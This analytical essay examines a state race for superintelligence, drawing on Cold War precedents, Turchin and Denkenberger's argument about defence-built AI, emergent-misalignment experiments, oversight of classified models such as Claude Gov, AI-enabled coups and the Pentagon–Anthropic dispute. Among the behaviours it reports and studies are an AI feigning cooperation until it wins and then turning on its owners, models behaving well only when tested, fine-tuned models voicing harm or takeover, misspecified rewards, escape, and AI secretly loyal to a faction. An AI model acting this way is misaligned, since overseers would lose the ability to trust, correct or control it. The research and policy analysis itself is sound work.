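In both the exercises and the historical cases, leaders acted on poor information about a rival. American intelligence overestimated Germany's bomb programme, underestimated the Soviet one and then greatly overestimated Soviet missiles. RAND's players faced similar doubts and filled the gaps with their existing beliefs. In a RAND podcast, *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger said that a race for AGI is especially open to misunderstanding because it is all about expectations of the future. A government or company that exaggerates its progress in AI could, like Khrushchev with his boasting, provoke a build-up that leaves it worse off.

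Only the historical cases show what happens after the alarm proves false. The Manhattan Project and the Minuteman programme both continued, because by then they had other uses and powerful supporters. A two-hour game is too short for players to become attached to a programme, so the exercises are better evidence about the first days of a crisis than about whether a government would stop a programme it had started.

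A race for superintelligence would have some features that neither kind of evidence covers. The missile gap wasted money and provoked the Soviet Union, but surplus missiles could not design better missiles. AI systems might design better AI, so a mistaken build-up might create the capability that its leaders wrongly believed a rival had. It would also endanger its builders if they lost control of the result, a risk Truman did not face when he asked whether the Russians could make a hydrogen bomb.

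Private companies would also hold the most advanced systems by the time the government was alerted. Roosevelt could decide whether an American bomb project existed, but the president in Two Moonshots learns of AGI from a company that says it has already built it and wants help.

Governments might also have too little time to correct their mistakes. In *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. After Sputnik, American intelligence took almost four years to establish from photographs that there was no missile gap, and the superpowers took fifteen years to sign their first agreement limiting long-range missiles. If AI research sped up as the growth models allow, an intelligence explosion could begin and end within the time it took to disprove the missile gap.

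## Would a superintelligence built for defence be different?

If a state rushed to build superintelligence for its defence, the military purpose might affect the AI's values as well as when it arrived. Turchin and Denkenberger argued in 2018 that an AI created for national defence would begin runaway improvement faster than its rivals, but with distorted values. Lem had imagined military machines that grow because governments pay for them, whereas Turchin and Denkenberger try to explain why such a machine would outpace other AI.

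### How the argument works

Armies rarely pay for basic science, but they can greatly speed up research once it looks promising, as they did in the 1940s with nuclear weapons, rockets and computers. If AI offered a clear military advantage, the state might also take over civilian laboratories, as the Manhattan Project took over nuclear physics.

Turchin and Denkenberger then compare an AI that rebels early with one that works with its owners. The rebel has to escape and improve itself at the same time. Escaping is easiest for a small program that watches the outside world, but improving takes a larger program and long periods of work on itself. The rebel's makers are also its enemies. The helpful AI has none of these problems, and its owners can rescue it if a change to its own code makes it crash. The owners most likely to give their AI this much help are those who want power over the outside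 world, usually a military. If many teams compete, the winner will probably be one whose people and AI seek dominance together.

A superintelligence built for defence could end up with bad values in several ways. People who launch a dangerous AI while others hold back are likely to be unusually fond of risk and power, and an AI that faithfully adopts their goals will share those tastes. An AI built to fight will be better at violence than at negotiation, so it will tend to choose violence. It may never disarm, since there is always another possible enemy. Turchin and Denkenberger point to the Soviet Union, which spent heavily on arms even though its stated priority was the welfare of workers.

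The claim about money looks weaker now than in 2018, because private companies far outspend defence ministries on AI. It now depends on the state seizing those companies' chips and models. Armies are also slow to absorb new technology. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI study by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with senior national security figures. One of them, the former Navy secretary Richard Danzig, compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut.

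The comparison between the two AIs also leaves out the most likely competitor, a company whose AI is just as helpful. METR found that progress at Anthropic, a company that sells software, had roughly doubled in speed. A military project might have an advantage because it could let its AI do things a company could not lawfully allow, such as breaking into foreign computers to gain processing power.

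The claim about values conflicts with another part of the same paper. Turchin and Denkenberger accept a list of drives that almost any advanced AI would have, including a drive to protect its goals from change. An AI with that drive would resist drifting towards violence. They also argue that every AI with far-reaching goals, even a benevolent one, would have to arm itself against rivals. If so, a civilian origin would offer little protection, so a military origin would matter less than they suggest.

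### Do the owners and the AI want the same thing?

The argument depends on the owners and the AI sharing an aim, at least until they win. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that the AI could turn on its owners afterwards. But an AI that secretly wanted something else would have the same reason to cooperate until then, because it too would benefit from the chips, electricity and protection. Competition would therefore favour AIs that behave cooperatively, whatever they want. Even if a government's AI kept winning exercises and designing better weapons, the government could not tell from this whether the AI shared its aims.

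The owners may not agree among themselves either. A president may want to deter an attack, a general to win a war and a contractor to keep the programme going. All three could accept "winning" as a target for training, because victory and captured resources are easier to measure than most goals. But a measure always leaves something out. Suppose developers reward an air-defence system for each hostile aircraft it shoots down and penalise mistakes only lightly. It will learn to fire on aircraft that may not be hostile, even though everyone involved wanted safe skies.

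Turchin and Denkenberger also expect better methods of control to change who would risk launching a superintelligence. If nobody knows how to control one, even a reckless leader has reason to wait. Once a method exists, someone who wants to dominate others has less to fear from going ahead. Solving the control problem could therefore lead the people with the most worrying values to launch sooner.

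### Does narrow training change the whole system?

Experiments with current models partly test the claim about distorted values. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on examples of code with security flaws. Its answers to questions on unrelated subjects then sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

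*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) suggests that a defence ministry that fine-tuned a model to refuse fewer requests could accidentally produce one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. The paper's own results are less alarming. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 models with publicly available weights on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. In one test, the models completed a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. One model's completion after training on secure code was that it would end the friendship, while the completion from its copy trained on insecure code was that it would track the person down and shoot them.

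Only two of the 12 open models consistently showed the wider misbehaviour, though GPT-4o did too. It usually appeared after a model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the wider misbehaviour and kept at least 90% of the new skill.

This is good news for a careful ministry, but the two open models that changed consistently were among the largest. Models that behaved better at the start also tended to worsen more. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better overall. Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites research that found it across model families, sizes and training methods, and treats its cause as an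 open question.

These experiments support part of Turchin and Denkenberger's claim, since a small amount of training on one task can change a model's behaviour far outside it. They do not show that training for military work has this effect. The insecure code was harmful in itself, because it exposed users to attack without warning them. A model that learns to plan supply convoys is not learning to harm its users in this way. Training a model to deceive an enemy, or to stop refusing requests, is more like the insecure-code training.

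Researchers could investigate this without a superintelligence. They could train copies of one model on military logistics, civilian logistics and battlefield deception, then ask all three the same unrelated questions. If only the copy trained on deception changed, a ministry could keep that work in a separate system. If the copy trained on military logistics became more hostile than the one trained on civilian logistics, Turchin and Denkenberger's case would be much stronger. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict how it would respond to particular questions afterwards, so a ministry might be able to look for weak points in advance.

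### Who can check a secret system?

Secrecy would limit who could run such tests and who would learn the results. Contradictions between the published studies of emergent misalignment came to light partly because different teams could repeat the same experiment. Few people would have the clearance to repeat one on a classified model.

A lawsuit has shown how little an AI developer can know about its own model once the military is using it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security users that the Pentagon began using in March 2025. Safeguards on the commercial version look for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, whereas a monitor on Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's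 requests, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Anthropic would therefore learn of bad behaviour by Claude Gov on a classified network only if the customer reported it.

The Pentagon does have its own checks. It and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. As the customer, the Pentagon has good reason to look for the developer's mistakes. If the state built the AI itself, it would be both customer and developer. It could recreate some of that independence, as the United States does by having its two nuclear design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, review each other's secret work.

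Such reviews take time, but in its January strategy memo the Department of War (2026) made it a main condition for buying AI that the military can deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The memo also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and listed testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. A month may be enough to test an office assistant, but probably not a system that behaves well whenever it notices a test. MINT Research's literature review, *AI in War and by the Military*, reports an argument by Cohen and colleagues that, for this reason, no test of sufficiently capable planning agents can be both safe and informative.

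Companies keep secrets too. The same review cites Stix and colleagues, who expect AI companies to use their most capable systems internally first, out of public view. A company can let outsiders in, as Anthropic did with METR, even if it limits what they publish. A classified project would probably allow less outside scrutiny, but the difference is one of degree.

### Supervision at machine speed

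A person can approve every action an AI takes and still have little control. One project in the Department of War memo is to develop AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Suppose an AI proposes 2,000 targets a day to ten officers, who divide them up and each work 12 hours. They have 3.6 minutes for each proposal. If the AI becomes fast enough to propose 100,000, they have about four seconds. MINT Research relays a warning by Hendrycks and his co-authors that overloaded operators end up accepting everything.

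An army could hire more officers or make its AI wait, but waiting puts it at a disadvantage if the enemy's AI doesn't wait. Turchin and Denkenberger compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse in share prices. Two military AIs that had been stable for months might start attacking each other within minutes or less, before anyone understood why.

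Launching nuclear weapons is the clearest example of a decision that people may want to keep for themselves. Several nuclear powers have given assurances that humans will decide on launches, and Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed this in November 2024. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep to it. A weaker state that was losing ground might want automatic retaliation in case an attack killed its leaders before they could respond. The Soviet Union built a system for this purpose, known as the "dead hand", though by most accounts the deployed version passed launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker rather than firing by itself.

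Keeping those officers can matter. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

A better warning system would make fewer mistakes, but automatic retaliation could still be a terrible idea. In an invented example where a real attack comes once in 10,000 years on average and a false alarm once in ten, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If AI cut false alarms to one a century, about 99 in 100 alarms would still be false. Turchin and Denkenberger add that people would find it harder to recognise a mistake by an AI-driven system.

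AI might also be calmer than a frightened leader. Rendall and colleagues accept that delegating decisions to AI could make them more rational, but they cite Kenneth Payne's suggestion that, in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI that assumed leaders always calculate rationally might have made errors that American and Soviet officials avoided. A state could get most of the benefit by letting AI advise and people decide, provided that the people still questioned the advice.

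Goldstein and Salib noted that a rival's AI lead could also push a nuclear state towards automatic launch. The more the leading government saw its own build-up as defensive, the less likely it would be to foresee this.

### Who gives the orders?

Aschenbrenner warned that robots that never disobey could keep a dictator in power. According to MINT Research's summary, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use AI to seize power even in a democracy. The group might replace human supporters with AI that obeyed only its members, build AI that seemed to serve everyone but was secretly loyal to them, or keep superhuman abilities, such as hacking, to itself.

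A defence build-up would put many of the tools needed to seize power in one place. Robots can use force without soldiers' consent, few people are allowed to inspect classified systems, and an AI that can break into foreign command networks could also break into its own country's. Katzke and Futerman are concerned that a state could lose its constitutional government even if it won the race. That risk depends on who can retrain the system and whether one person alone can order it to act, as well as on politicians' characters.

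No coup has yet relied on AI, so the case for worrying about one rests on reasoning about incentives. American forces also answer to Congress and the courts, and a coup would need commanders at many levels to go along or fail to notice. A single project with most of the country's computing power would weaken those protections more than a build-up spread across several agencies and companies. An AI that refused illegal orders would help, but someone would have to decide which orders it treated as illegal. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over a version of that question.

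### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each. He said the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, because the government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but thought current AI was too unreliable to run them.

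According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February. But he said the Pentagon had other suppliers who had never raised them, and that no supplier would hold a veto. If Anthropic did not give way by 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created to address sabotage by adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

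Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth's best argument was about accountability, since voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

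Courts disagreed about whether the punishment was lawful. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had justified the label partly by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the court found no evidence that the company could do this to a deployed model. Meanwhile, the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities.

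In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design it to refuse tasks the Pentagon thought its contract allowed (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported the government's opposition on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely.

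The two rulings differ less about the technology than they seem to. Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon already has, but it trains the next one. Training can make an AI refuse a use that a contract can only forbid. For a superintelligence, control over training would matter most, and a state that wanted no outside limits would have a strong reason to do the training itself.

The dispute also gives some support to the idea that states select certain kinds of developer. In a brief covered in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warned that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to such a label. Companies that want military contracts will notice that risk. But the continued interest in Mythos shows that the government was also reluctant to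 give up a capable model from a company it had blacklisted. None of this is evidence that military use had distorted Claude's behaviour.

### The case for state control

The best reason to put a superintelligence under state control is security. MINT Research cites Harris and Harris (2025), who want a government-backed project because they consider today's AI sites too exposed to spies and saboteurs. A thief who stole a model could remove its developer's safeguards, so a careful company with weak security may be more dangerous than a less careful state that guards its work well. But governments can demand better protection without owning the laboratory. Anthropic, for example, went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret clearance.

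A state could also release AI more slowly than a company, since it has no shareholders and doesn't need to sell anything. It might keep a model that could design pathogens away from the public for years. That would do little about a model that was already running weapons or military networks. The state could still deploy AI very quickly within its armed forces, and the Pentagon's 30-day target shows that a government can be impatient too.

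Hegseth's argument about accountability is strong in principle but weaker for secret projects, because voters and legislators cannot punish decisions they never hear about. Anthropic won its August ruling within six months partly because the dispute was public and it could afford to sue. Even in public disputes, judges are cautious in wartime. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the Washington court refused to suspend the label, citing an active military conflict. MINT Research describes a prediction by Hellström (2012) that people will increasingly blame autonomous weapons for what they do, which would benefit the officials who deployed them.

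One encouraging precedent for a military running a dangerous technology in secret is the US Navy, which has operated nuclear reactors at sea since 1955 and, by its own account, has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran a specialised office that controlled reactor design and crew training, and could insist on its standards when others wanted to move faster. The Soviet navy, in a hurry to match the Americans, had several serious accidents. In 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight of the crew died of radiation sickness within weeks.

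Both navies were secretive military organisations, so they differed mainly in pace and in whether anyone had the authority to say no. The evidence for distorted values is too thin to show that a superintelligence built for defence would be inherently worse than a commercial one. The stronger reasons for concern are that a hurried state project would have fewer outside checks and would concentrate power in fewer hands. A build-up that kept developers, military users and safety evaluators separate could gain much of the security without those problems. It would need an office with as much authority over AI as Rickover had over naval reactors, but the board the Pentagon created in January has the power to waive safety requirements, not to enforce them.
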